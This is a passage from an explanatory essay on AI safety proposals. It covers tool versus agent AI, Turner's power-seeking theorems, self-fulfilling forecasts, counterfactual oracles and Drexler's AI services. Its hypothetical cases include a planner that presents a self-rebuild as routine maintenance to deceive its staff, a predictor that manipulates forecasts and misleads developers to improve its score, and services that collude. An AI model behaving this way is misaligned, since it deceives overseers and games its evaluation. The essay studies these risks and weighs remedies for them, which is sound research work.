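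The score for the charity's plan covers ten days, so a plan that leaves the agent running on the eleventh day scores the same as one that switches it off. If switching it off takes any time away from answering letters, the plan that leaves it running scores higher. The word "stop" helps only if the score includes whatever the user wants to stop.

The commenter answered that people already set limited goals when they ask Google Maps for a route. Someone else pointed out that Google had narrowed the search in advance, probably by hand, and that doing this safely for a general planner is the hard part. The reply was that an AI with human-level command of language could narrow a request from context, as a person would. This is a good point, and Karnofsky's program had a step for it. However, understanding an unstated wish protects the user only if the score also includes that wish.

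#### Readers and charges

People might refuse the conversion when they read the plan. A commenter on the 2012 post suspected that Karnofsky had in mind a more transparent and much less powerful tool than Armstrong did, and suggested that people could use weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones. Another commenter said that nobody can interpret all the numbers inside a spam filter, but people understand how the algorithm works and what to adjust. Someone replied that most other machine learning methods are harder to understand than that filter.

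Armstrong expected an efficient plan to consist of steps such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, or perhaps a sequence of commands to type. The user would then depend on the AI's summary, and he thought that producing a good summary was nearly the whole problem. If developers scored summaries by whether people in the future would agree that they were good, the top plan might be to turn the AI into an agent that rewires people's minds so that they agree. Developers couldn't solve this by choosing the best of several sample summaries, because they wouldn't know what each one summarised. They could train the AI on small problems with known answers, but success there would not guarantee good summaries of plans that affect humanity's whole future. This is a serious difficulty for plans on that scale, but a person could read the charity's plan and see the rebuild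 in it.

A penalty in the score would not depend on anyone noticing, but it has to be large enough and apply to the right things. The rebuild's lead is 15*T* − 75 letters, where *T* is the number of days available, so a longer deadline requires a larger penalty. A penalty of 80 is enough for ten days, when the lead is 75, but not for eleven, when it is 90. At a hundred days the lead is 1,425.

The planner can also avoid the penalty without intending to. Suppose staff could spend four days building a separate agent that answers 25 letters a day. That plan answers 150 letters and leaves the planner unchanged, so it incurs no penalty and beats the direct plan. Developers would have to extend the penalty to plans that build new AI systems, then to plans that hire someone else to build them, and so on. They might also end up penalising harmless improvements that the user wanted. If the user asked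 for a better assistant, for example, a penalty on every new AI system would apply to building it.

A more general approach is to penalize plans for the size of their effects. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, describes a method that penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Turner discussed the paper in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. A planner that became a capable agent would change how well it could achieve those goals a great deal, so the penalty would be large. The penalty for building a separate agent is less clear, because it depends on whether the planner could use that agent for its own purposes. A commenter in the 2014 thread warned that anyone who could write a truly limited goal would have solved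 the problem of reducing an AI's impact, and most of the problem of Friendly AI as well. The claim about Friendly AI seems too strong, because a planner could have little impact without knowing much about what people value, although developers would still need to decide which effects count.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Anyone can choose numbers that make rebuilding the best plan. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied how often gaining or keeping power is best across many possible goals. They used Markov decision processes, mathematical models of choice, with a finite number of states. In each state an agent takes an action, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. A discount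 rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts.

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average, over a range of reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R* is a reward function drawn at random, *V* is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state *s*, and E denotes the average. Subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't control. The fraction keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

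The proof works by swapping rewards between states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can either die immediately or survive and get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, and a fruit does in the other four. For each assignment that makes death best, swapping death's value with that of either fruit gives two assignments that make survival best.

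The main theorem applies the same reasoning to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. It compares two groups of situations in which the agent could remain forever. If swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller group into part of the larger, and neither group shares states with the agent's other relevant long-run options, then optimal policies tend to end up in the larger group. Shutdown is often a state with no exit, so optimal policies tend to avoid it if the agent has several other places to stay. A related result holds for every discount rate, but it requires symmetries that Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy.

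In the theorem, "tend" refers to the versions of a reward function made by shuffling its rewards among the states. For any reward function, at least as many of these versions favour the larger group as favour the smaller one. The theorem counts each version equally, but developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards, and some versions may be much more likely in practice than others.

The theorem concerns where an agent ends up and doesn't cover the route it takes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a model in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, and the second with probability 2/3. In that model, seeking power is usually a detour, as the rebuild would be for a charity with four days left.

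Turner and colleagues proved their results only for optimal policies in finite models, though they expected the main conclusions to generalise. Turner has since called optimality a misleading way to frame alignment. Turner and Tadepalli point out that agents can't observe the whole real world, and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They add that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward afterwards.

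Their paper replaces optimality with a broader condition, retargetability. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If every setting that leads to the smaller set has *n* distinct variants that lead to the larger, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. A procedure that always picks the same outcome is not retargetable. A planner that can pursue any goal its user enters is a natural candidate, but a procedure that picks outcomes at random also qualifies, because it lands in the larger set more often. So a tendency to seek power in this sense is not evidence that a system wants power.

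#### From policies to reported plans

An optimal policy is still optimal if a program prints it instead of carrying it out. So if a planner finds the optimal policy in a model that meets the theorem's conditions, the theorem applies to the plan it reports.

However, the theorem is about the power of whoever takes the actions in the model. If the charity's staff take them, the theorem implies that the best plan will tend to keep the staff's options open. That could mean keeping the planner running and easy to alter, but also keeping the ability to replace it or switch it off. A plan that handed everything to an agent nobody could stop would leave the staff with less power by this measure. It could still be the best plan for a particular goal, such as answering letters, because the theorem covers most versions of a goal, not all. The theorem gives Armstrong's argument some support by showing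 that preserving options is useful for many goals, but it does not show that a planner's reports will tend to increase the planner's own power.

The theorem applies to the planner itself if the planner is the agent in the model and its printouts are the actions. But then the planner chooses what to print because of what will happen afterwards, and it is no longer the kind of tool Karnofsky described.

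### Ranking plans and ranking printouts

Suppose the charity's staff would refuse any plan that they knew would turn the planner into an agent. One possible planner ranks plans by what would happen if staff carried them out. It ranks rebuilding itself as an agent first, since that would get 175 letters answered, and it labels the plan accurately. The staff refuse, use the direct plan and answer 100 letters. The planner has recommended something dangerous, but the likelihood that staff would refuse did not affect its recommendation.

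Another planner ranks possible printouts by what would happen after staff read them. If the printout describes the rebuild honestly, staff would refuse, and the result would be 100 letters. If it presents the same steps as routine maintenance, the result would be 175 letters, so the planner prints the misleading version. It behaves as if it wants staff to follow the plan, even if it has no feelings.

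In the 2014 thread, a commenter doubted that a tool would be sneaky, because openly asking for more freedom is usually a more efficient way to cure cancer than an elaborate deception. Someone replied with a similar example, in which a planner has two versions of a plan to become an agent and acquire resources. One version describes the plan accurately, and the other describes it as a way to give everyone a hug and a pony. People would stop the first, so the planner proposes the second. This answers the commenter if the planner ranks plans by what would happen after it printed them, because the description affects whether people carry out the plan. If the planner ranks plans by what would happen once people carried them out, a false description doesn't raise a plan's score.

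Commenters on the 2012 post had already identified the issue. One argued that a tool only reports the plans with the highest scores and doesn't try to produce whatever output would maximise the score. Another replied that this depends on what the score measures. If it includes how people respond to seeing the plan, the planner is choosing its output for the effects it will have, but leaving those responses out may make it harder to specify what makes a plan good.

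This difficulty arises because plans have to be realistic. Armstrong gave the example of a plan to kill everybody one at a time. People would become suspicious after the first few deaths and stop, so the plan would fail and get a low score. He inferred that a tool would propose only plans that people wouldn't want to stop until it was too late. A planner can reach this result by predicting how people behave while they carry out the plan, even if it doesn't consider how anyone reacts to reading it. Developers could tell it to assume that the user will complete every step. But the plan may also need cooperation from suppliers, officials and the public, and a planner that assumed their cooperation too would produce plans that don't work.

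Armstrong accepted in the comments that there was "some daylight" between superintelligent tools and agents. He expected them to produce different outcomes from the same task but to be dangerous in broadly similar ways. The difference in danger seems larger for a planner that ranks plans and describes them accurately, because its users can refuse a plan they recognise would turn it into an agent. Users are much less safe if that change is a side effect of a plan too long for anyone to follow. They are also less safe if developers train the planner by rewarding it for what users achieve after reading its reports, since that rewards persuasive reports as well as good plans.

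## A predictor that reasons about the effects of its own answers

A predictor's answers can change the events it predicts, because people act on forecasts. This is true even though a predictor doesn't rank plans, unlike the charity's planner, which printed a misleading description because staff would then follow the plan. If a trusted system tells customers that their bank will probably fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank may fail as a result. More than one forecast could therefore prove accurate, and something has to determine which one the system gives.

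Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a lender who expects an applicant to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that this happens whenever a model's prediction concerns people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also includes forecasts that make themselves false. For example, drivers who hear of a coming traffic jam may avoid the road and prevent it.

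Let *f*(*p*) be the chance of an event after the system has announced a chance of *p*. An answer *p* is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which means it is still accurate once people have heard it.

### How a score picks between honest answers

A common way to grade a forecast is the quadratic score, which assigns a loss of (*x* − *p*)², where *p* is the reported probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the real chance is *q*, the expected loss is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². When the forecast has no effect on the event, *q* is fixed and reporting *p* = *q* minimizes the expected loss, so the score rewards honesty. For a self-consistent forecast, *q* equals *p* and the expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*).

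Suppose that announcing a 2% chance of a bank run makes the chance 2%, and announcing 60% makes it 60%. The expected losses are 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both answers are honest, but developers who select a predictor for the score it earns after its forecasts are public will favour one that gives the first answer, because that answer's expected loss is about twelve times smaller.

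The bank benefits from this only by luck. If announcing 98% made a run 98% likely, the expected loss would also be 0.0196. The expected loss, *p*(1 − *p*), is largest at 50% and falls to zero at either end, so minimizing it favors outcomes that are nearly certain, whether they are good or bad.

The pull can also lead away from honest answers altogether. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank whose customers respond to forecasts according to the formula *f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9). Three answers are self-consistent. Working out the losses for these and for one further answer gives:

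| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The predictor minimizes its loss by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is false and is also the worst one for the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at an extreme.

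Sometimes no honest answer exists, because every forecast would be wrong once people acted on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast above 70% triggers the care and so is far too high, while any forecast of 70% or less leaves these patients without it and so is too low. The predictor gets its best score, an expected loss of 0.13, by forecasting exactly 70%. The patients then go without the care and 90% of them die. A forecast above 70% would save most of them, but its expected loss would be at least 0.41.

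The 2023 review *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner) distinguishes learning from steering. A predictor can lower its error by understanding the world better or by moving the world toward its forecasts, and developers can't tell from the score alone which has happened.

Even when steering would score well, something has to cause a predictor to do it, and Hudson lists several ways this could happen. The system might search through possible forecasts and choose by expected score. Developers might keep whichever predictors do best in use, or competition between companies might select for them. Or a system trained on historical records might apply what it learned in a setting where its forecasts have influence.

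### The Predict-O-Matic

LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* warns that predictors could come to seek goals and influence people through their predictions. Its reading list includes "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), a short story by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski. In the story, a company is building a machine to forecast everything, and an intern objects that its forecasts will influence events. If it forecasts that stocks will rise, people will buy and push prices up. Since the machine could give several valid answers that lead to different futures, it needs some way to choose. The head of the company suggests choosing at random, but the intern thinks far too much is at stake for that and wants the machine to pick the best future, which would mean teaching it human values.

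The intern's proposal would bring back the problem the company hoped to avoid by building a predictor. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes make the same point about choosing the better of two honest forecasts. They prefer an oracle that ignores the consequences of its answers entirely.

The story also gives a reason to doubt that accuracy always favours a predictable world. If a system rewards its parts for forecasting better than one another, as a market rewards traders, a part can gain by causing a surprise that only it predicted. A chief executive could profit in the same way by betting against the company's shares and then ruining the company.

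### Choosing the code for a successor

Suppose developers want to know which of two changes to a predictor's code would make it a better assistant. They ask the predictor for the chance that each change would raise users' ratings, install the change it gives the higher chance, and score it on what happens. Change A has a 50% chance of success and change B has a 25% chance.

If the predictor reports honestly, the developers install A and its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it reports only 20% for A, they install B and its expected loss is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The predictor therefore improves its score by steering the developers away from the better change, and they never find out because they never run A. The probabilities come from an example by Othman and Sandholm that Hudson retells. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the user always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule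 for a single predictor can remove this problem without treating some outcomes as better than others.

The choice of code also affects what later versions must predict. One change might help the next version answer users' hardest questions, while another might encourage users to ask routine ones. Rubi and Johannes note that a predictor that optimises for total accuracy over many questions has an incentive to bring about a rapid stream of easy queries. Such a predictor would favour the second change. A "myopic" predictor, which treats each answer in isolation, has no such incentive. Rubi and Johannes think training may well produce myopia by default, but they know of no way to guarantee it.

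Developers could also cause this drift by repeatedly asking the current version for improvements and keeping the successor that scores best in use. Versions whose advice made users more predictable would tend to be kept, even if each version treated its answers in isolation. Code review might not reveal this, since each change could be a reasonable feature. Developers would have to check whether a successor scored better because it predicted better or because it faced easier questions, which they could do by testing both versions on the same set of old questions.

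### Predicting as if nobody will read the answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which answers as if nobody would read its answer. With a small probability, a random process hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores the forecast after the event. If the answer isn't hidden, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads it.

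The oracle's reward is its score if the answer stays hidden (event *E*) and 0 otherwise. It can therefore earn a reward only when its answer has no readers to influence, so its best policy is to report the honest probability given *E*. For the bank, that is the chance of a run if no forecast appears. Even an oracle inclined to escape earns no reward by manipulating its readers, provided that it can't tamper with the automatic scorer.

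This removes the incentive, and for warnings it also produces the forecast people want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes the answer will lead people to prevent them. The paper offers a variant in which the hiding happens only inside the model the system uses for planning.

This makes the oracle less accurate about the world in which people do read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. After a public forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate, but training did not reward the oracle for finding it. The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public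 ones.

Questions also need an outcome that somebody can check while the answer stays hidden. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when nobody has seen the forecast. This seriously limits the method for an AI that builds things, and makes it much better suited to forecasts about code than to writing code. An automatic system could install a proposed change and run a fixed set of tests on it. But it couldn't judge a proposed assistant without letting people use the assistant, and then the answer that was supposed to stay hidden would affect them.

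Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. It could pick one of five programs written by people, but it couldn't write a new one.

Other oracles can undo the protection. If developers respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer has to account for the effects of the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores its own influence but predicts the other's, and the only stable result is a self-consistent forecast. If many companies consulted predictors about AI development, this problem would arise all the time.

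### Fixed data and competing predictors

A simpler remedy is to train the predictor only on records of the past. Its outputs can't change last year's bank failures, so it earns no reward by steering events. Bengio's group aims for a stricter version of this, called consequence invariance, in which training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

Rubi and Johannes explain that old data may not be enough, because many different policies fit it equally well but can give different forecasts once people start to act on them. Suppose that both "80% A, 20% B" and "30% A, 70% B" would be self-consistent. A predictor that maximises its expected score gives the first. A predictor that simply reports its estimates doesn't choose between them by score and settles on one in some other way. Rubi and Johannes suspect that training favours the second kind of predictor, because it has one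 fewer calculation to make. This argument from simplicity is plausible, but nobody has a test for it.

The protection also weakens when developers update the predictor with newer records, which include the effects of its earlier answers. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John Maxwell, 2019), a reply to Demski's story, gives an example from a commenter. Whenever a system predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and whenever it predicts B, B always happens. The system assumes that its predictions have no effect, and it predicts each outcome as often as it expects that outcome to occur. Suppose it starts by predicting A 50% of the time and adjusts to the observed frequency after each large batch of predictions. Each adjustment multiplies A's share by 0.99, so the share halves after 69 adjustments. Eventually the system predicts only B, which could be a disaster, even though it never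 tried to bring B about.

Oesterheld and colleagues recommend holding the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast toward it, then observing the new outcome and repeating. When this process settles, the forecast is honest, and the method never compares one self-consistent answer with another. In their bank example, a starting forecast of 50% ends up at 10%, and one of 65% ends up at 90%. The starting point therefore determines whether the bank probably survives. The method is better than searching for the most predictable future, but it is close to the random choice that worried Demski's intern.

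Developers could instead change the scoring rule. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. However, the rule must penalize errors at some probabilities enormously more than errors at others, and it still favors extreme forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no rule can provide the same guarantee.

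Hudson makes more progress by asking two or more predictors and scoring each one relative to the others. In the example of the two code changes, if both predictors understate A and the developers install B, both have an easier event to predict, but neither gains an advantage because their scores are relative. If only one predictor understates A, at 20%, and the developers act on the more favourable forecast for each change, they install A. The dishonest predictor then has an expected loss of 0.34, which is 0.09 worse than the honest predictor's 0.25.

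Hudson proves that, in equilibrium, the user takes the action they would most prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and every predictor reports honestly about that action. Scoring rules that treat outcomes alike can achieve this only if they are zero-sum, meaning the predictors' scores always add up to zero. Developers are therefore unlikely to get the right incentives by accident. The user can also search a large set of options efficiently, because the number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the number of options. A million candidate programs would take about 20 rounds of halving.

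The proof assumes all the predictors know the true probabilities and reach an equilibrium. The method gives them only a weak incentive to be honest about actions the user doesn't take, although some randomness in the user's choices can strengthen that incentive. Hudson tested the method in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Ordinary training produced predictors that influenced the choice of action, and the user's results stopped improving early. Under competitive scoring, the results kept improving. Competitive scoring also reduced manipulation that a predictor had already learned.

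This is the best of the remedies for choosing between finished programs, since it doesn't require anyone to hide answers or give up accuracy. But two copies of one model may make the same mistake about a program, and competition won't expose it. The developers also still have to decide which outcomes they want, and if they ask only about user ratings, they will get honest forecasts of user ratings and nothing else.

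### Can a predictor improve itself without knowing itself?

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steven Byrnes (2019) suggested keeping the predictor ignorant of itself. Its world model would not label anything as the predictor, its actions or their effects. It might know from news stories that a supercomputer in Mexico runs an AI project, but it wouldn't conclude that the project was "me". Users would ask about other people. For example, to find a cure for cancer, they could ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years, then try the treatment in that scenario.

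Byrnes thought such an oracle could still guide its own improvement if users described a self-unaware oracle to it in the third person and asked how scientists might make that type of system better. The basic idea is sound, because improving a program requires knowledge about it, and that knowledge is equally useful whether it comes from the program itself or from elsewhere.

The difficulty is keeping the oracle unaware of itself. A commenter on the post agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe but thought that nobody knows how to build one. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training for accuracy could produce that knowledge. Maxwell was more optimistic, arguing that a learning system doesn't automatically understand itself, just as people aren't born neuroscientists despite having brains. A commenter replied that a system that has to model itself would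 store the same information in both its prediction machinery and its description of that machinery, unless the two were merged. Training tends to favour simpler models, so it might merge them. Maxwell and the commenter didn't resolve this, but asking the system to improve itself makes merging more likely because it gives the system detailed information about its own workings.

A predictor's ignorance of itself may not prevent self-fulfilling answers either. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell's follow-up, describes a predictor that simulates another predictor, which simulates another, and so on. Each layer can bring the forecast closer to a self-consistent one, even if the first predictor never recognises itself.

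For most questions, Byrnes proposed avoiding this by asking about a world without AI oracles. For example, a user could ask how a group without access to one might cure Alzheimer's disease. But that doesn't work when the question is how to improve an AI oracle, particularly if the answer depends on how people will respond to the improved version.

A predictor that developers prevent from modelling itself could still design some of its own improvements. For example, they could ask it which change to a forecasting program would most reduce the program's errors on ten years of old weather records. The answer doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to a forecast, and they can check it by running the program. They couldn't use the predictor to design a better assistant, because it would have to predict how people will use the assistant, which means modelling a system very much like itself.

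They would also have to check that each new version was still ignorant of its own influence, since a change might improve its forecasts by giving it information about that influence. Byrnes hoped that formal verification could help with this. Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he wrote that the original post "wasn't a great post" and warned that a learning system may do something even if its training gives it no incentive to.

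## Drexler's AI services, and whether safe parts make a safe whole

The planners and predictors in the earlier proposals are single systems that must each stay safe while handling whatever users ask. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that nobody needs such a system. He expects companies to keep developing separate AI services, such as translation, driving and aircraft design, until together they cover every task people want done. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary of the same title, defines a service as an AI system that does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time.

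The collection can become comprehensive because one of its services develops new ones. Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can also automate AI research, which is made up of such tasks. Progress in AI could then become extremely fast without any single system rewriting itself. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, notes a parallel with nanotechnology, where Drexler has advocated precise manufacturing rather than machines that copy themselves.

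### Building a service without changing the builder

Drexler thinks the distinction between learning a skill and building something matters much less for software than for people. A person changes their own brain by learning to program, which is different from changing a machine by writing a program. But a computer system gains a new ability through new code, and that code can go into a separate product instead, leaving the system that wrote it unchanged.

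Drexler also separates learning from competence. A self-driving car can drive well without learning as it drives. A company can collect data from a thousand cars, which gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, then train a new version centrally and test it before release. A car that rewrote its own software would learn only from its own trips, and nobody would have tested the result.

Translation is his main example of a safe service. Suppose a client wants a system that translates medical leaflets. Drexler describes the kinds of service involved, and together they would handle the request roughly like this:

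| Stage | What the service receives | What developers optimise it for |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The request, the client's answers to questions, and a model of what people approve of | A task description that the client accepts |
| Design | The description, a library of components and a computing budget | A design that should translate well for its cost |
| Training | The design and many pairs of matching sentences | Few errors on those sentences |
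| Testing | The trained translator and sentences kept out of training | Finding mistakes |
| Release | One leaflet at a time | An accurate translation at low cost |
| Upgrading | Errors and corrections from many users | A better version, which goes back to testing |

The sentence pairs, the scoring and the budget define the task well enough that nobody has to write a formal definition of translation. The finished translator might know a lot about chemistry and history, but it only turns one text into another. The design service never translates leaflets itself.

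Drexler argues that strong optimisation makes such a service safer. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that didn't add speed. If developers penalise computing time, a translator that uses it to make long-term plans will score worse than one that only translates. He writes that optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination." The charity's planner had a similar reason not to rebuild itself when it had fewer than five days.

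This argument is good for the training stage, where the translator is scored on matching a fixed set of sentences and gets no reward for influencing readers. The upgrading stage is less safe, because developers might keep whichever version users like best or use most. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with people and making conversations as long as possible. Each reply is a small task, but the objective rewards a lasting effect on a person. A request for a better assistant could easily lead to the same kind of scoring.

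It is also debatable whether the arrangement avoids self-modification. The translator's builders don't change, but a client could ask for a better design service, and the existing one would help make its own replacement. Drexler calls this recursive improvement of technology and says no part of the process corresponds to a "self" that improves. But in the broad sense of self-modification, the collection is still modifying itself.

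The real advantage of Drexler's services is that each version is fixed, so people can test it before anything depends on it. This allows the test that Karnofsky's plan lacked. However, Drexler expects basic research on algorithms and training methods to run quickly with little human participation. People would set its objectives, monitor it from outside, and concentrate on applications. He thinks this is acceptable because research products don't act on the world directly. But a flaw that the monitors missed could end up in every application built with those products.

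### When tools add up to an agent

Even if every service in the table is safe, a system made from them could still be dangerous. A transistor is a harmless tool that only lets current through or blocks it. It doesn't model its users or try to trick them, yet an AI agent runs on transistors wired together. Being a tool is therefore not composable, meaning that a system can be made entirely of tools without being a tool itself.

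A system made of understandable parts may not be understandable as a whole. An engineer might know how transistors form a processor, how a compiler turns a program into instructions for it, and how to write and train a neural network, and still not know what the trained network is doing. Supervising the parts closely doesn't solve this, because someone could check every logic gate while a program ran, find nothing wrong, and have no idea that the program was emptying a bank account. Dividing AI work into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to check, but it leaves more of the risk in how the pieces fit together.

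People who favour dividing the work reasonably reply that developers can choose combinations of understandable parts that are themselves understandable, even if not every combination is. Engineers already build and maintain extremely complicated systems this way, and they achieved spaceflight by improving and combining many components. Making a safe whole would then be an engineering job. The danger would be that an equally powerful system that nobody understands might be much easier to build. Sceptics answer that engineers understand most large systems well enough to use them, but not well enough to guarantee their behaviour.

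The transistor example shows that certifying each service is not enough to certify the collection. It doesn't show how often safe services combine into something dangerous, since harmless programs such as word processors also run on transistors. The reply shows that safe combinations are possible, but it gives developers no reason to choose them when they cost more.

The safety of the whole system depends heavily on how its parts communicate. If they interact only in a few planned ways, developers can probably combine many of them before anything goes badly wrong. If the parts communicate in plain language, people can read their messages, but a service could still lose part of a request when it passes the work on, just as customers often fail to explain to a seller what they want.

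In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai raised a more realistic case than transistors, asking why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. If the user asked for a cure for cancer, making the plan would still be a limited task, but the plan might cause human extinction and include ways to deceive anyone who tried to stop it.

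Shah agreed that harmful instrumental goals could appear in the plan, but said they wouldn't be goals of the service that wrote it. People could read the plan, or have a model of human approval check it. Dai was imagining a hurried developer who had removed the part that made plans readable. Shah granted that the distinction did not clearly solve any major problem, but still saw a marked difference between this arrangement and an agent trained as a whole to pursue one long-term goal.

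Shah's distinction is useful because it shows where people can inspect the system, but it protects them only if they do. Once somebody connects the two services and stops reading the plans, the services together form an agent, even though neither is one by itself.

Drexler argues that a collection of AI services isn't equivalent to a single agent, because the services can compete and criticise one another and need not share a goal. He does not claim that such a collection is automatically safe. He accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and says that agent-like behaviour arising from interactions between services needs further study.

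Drexler even expects the collection of services to show "tropisms", tendencies that nobody plans, like a plant's growth toward light. Useful software survives because people keep it, and companies protect it from tampering. Research makes later versions more capable, and services acquire resources by selling something of value. The collection therefore tends to survive, improve and gain resources, all of which Bostrom lists as instrumental goals. Drexler compares it to an economy, which does these things without having a will. The comparison is fair, but an economy can also cause harm that nobody intends, such as polluting a river.

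#### Safe wholes from unsafe parts

A whole can also be safer than its parts. Drexler considers a group of superintelligent question-answering systems, any of which might try to deceive its users. Critics of such schemes worry that the systems would cooperate in the deception. He argues that developers can make this very difficult:

- Use many systems with different training, information and roles.
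- Have some propose answers and others look for faults, so that a single honest critic can expose a deception.
- Start each system afresh for every problem, with no memory of earlier ones.
- Give each system only the information its task requires.

A design service that deliberately hid a fault in a proposed translator would need every critic to stay silent, but it would not know who the critics were or be able to reward them later. This seems a strong defence against collusion, though like Hudson's competitive scoring, it is weaker against mistakes that the systems share.

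### Who combines the services

Ngo accepts that AI services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that can do nearly everything. His main objection is that services become harder to make safe as they get more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubts that many complex tasks divide neatly. While writing the critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revise it. It is hard to see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. Ngo doesn't deny that a capable AI might have separate parts, but he thinks it would be uncompetitive to require people to specify those parts, or even to understand them. Without that requirement, calling the parts "services" no longer helps show that the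 system is safe. As he points out, each lobe of the human brain would then count as a service, yet the whole brain can pursue open-ended goals.

Something also has to combine the services when a new task comes in. Ngo imagines an overseer trained to do this for any task. It would need broad knowledge of the world and excellent planning, and its training might have to cover very long periods to teach it to carry out complex plans. To produce a better assistant, for example, an overseer might commission a design, decide how to train the assistant, and monitor its users for months, which is much closer to an agent's job than translating a leaflet is. If the overseer acquired goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

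Ngo guesses that Drexler would say the overseer could itself consist of limited services. The dispute would then be about how well such an arrangement performs. The overseer poses a more serious difficulty for the services model than the transistor example does, because any collection of services that handles new tasks needs something to do the overseer's work.

Shah also expected services to come first and more integrated systems to replace them gradually. In computer vision and language processing, networks trained on a whole task, from input to final result, had eventually done better than those assembled from parts that people had designed. Shah expected the same to happen with most tasks, given enough data and computing power. In an email exchange, Drexler replied that broad abilities involve many different tasks, so no single training objective covers them all, and that reusable parts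 make a system more flexible. Shah agreed that a system built from parts would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but expected an integrated one to do better on the tasks it had trained for.

Shah also worried about the line between learning and competence. Some systems continue to learn or make plans while people are using them. Their behaviour can change after release even if their code stays the same, so tests done before release may not cover it.

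Ngo thinks a superintelligent collection of services would be significantly less likely than a unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe. He nevertheless recommends that technical researchers concentrate on agents, though he is less confident in this than in his other claims. He expects agents to overtake services eventually, and he doesn't trust global coordination to stop people from building them.

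### The incentive to build agents

Even developers who know how to keep a collection of services from becoming an agent may not want to. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that competition pushes developers to turn tools into agents, citing what people want and how AI systems learn.

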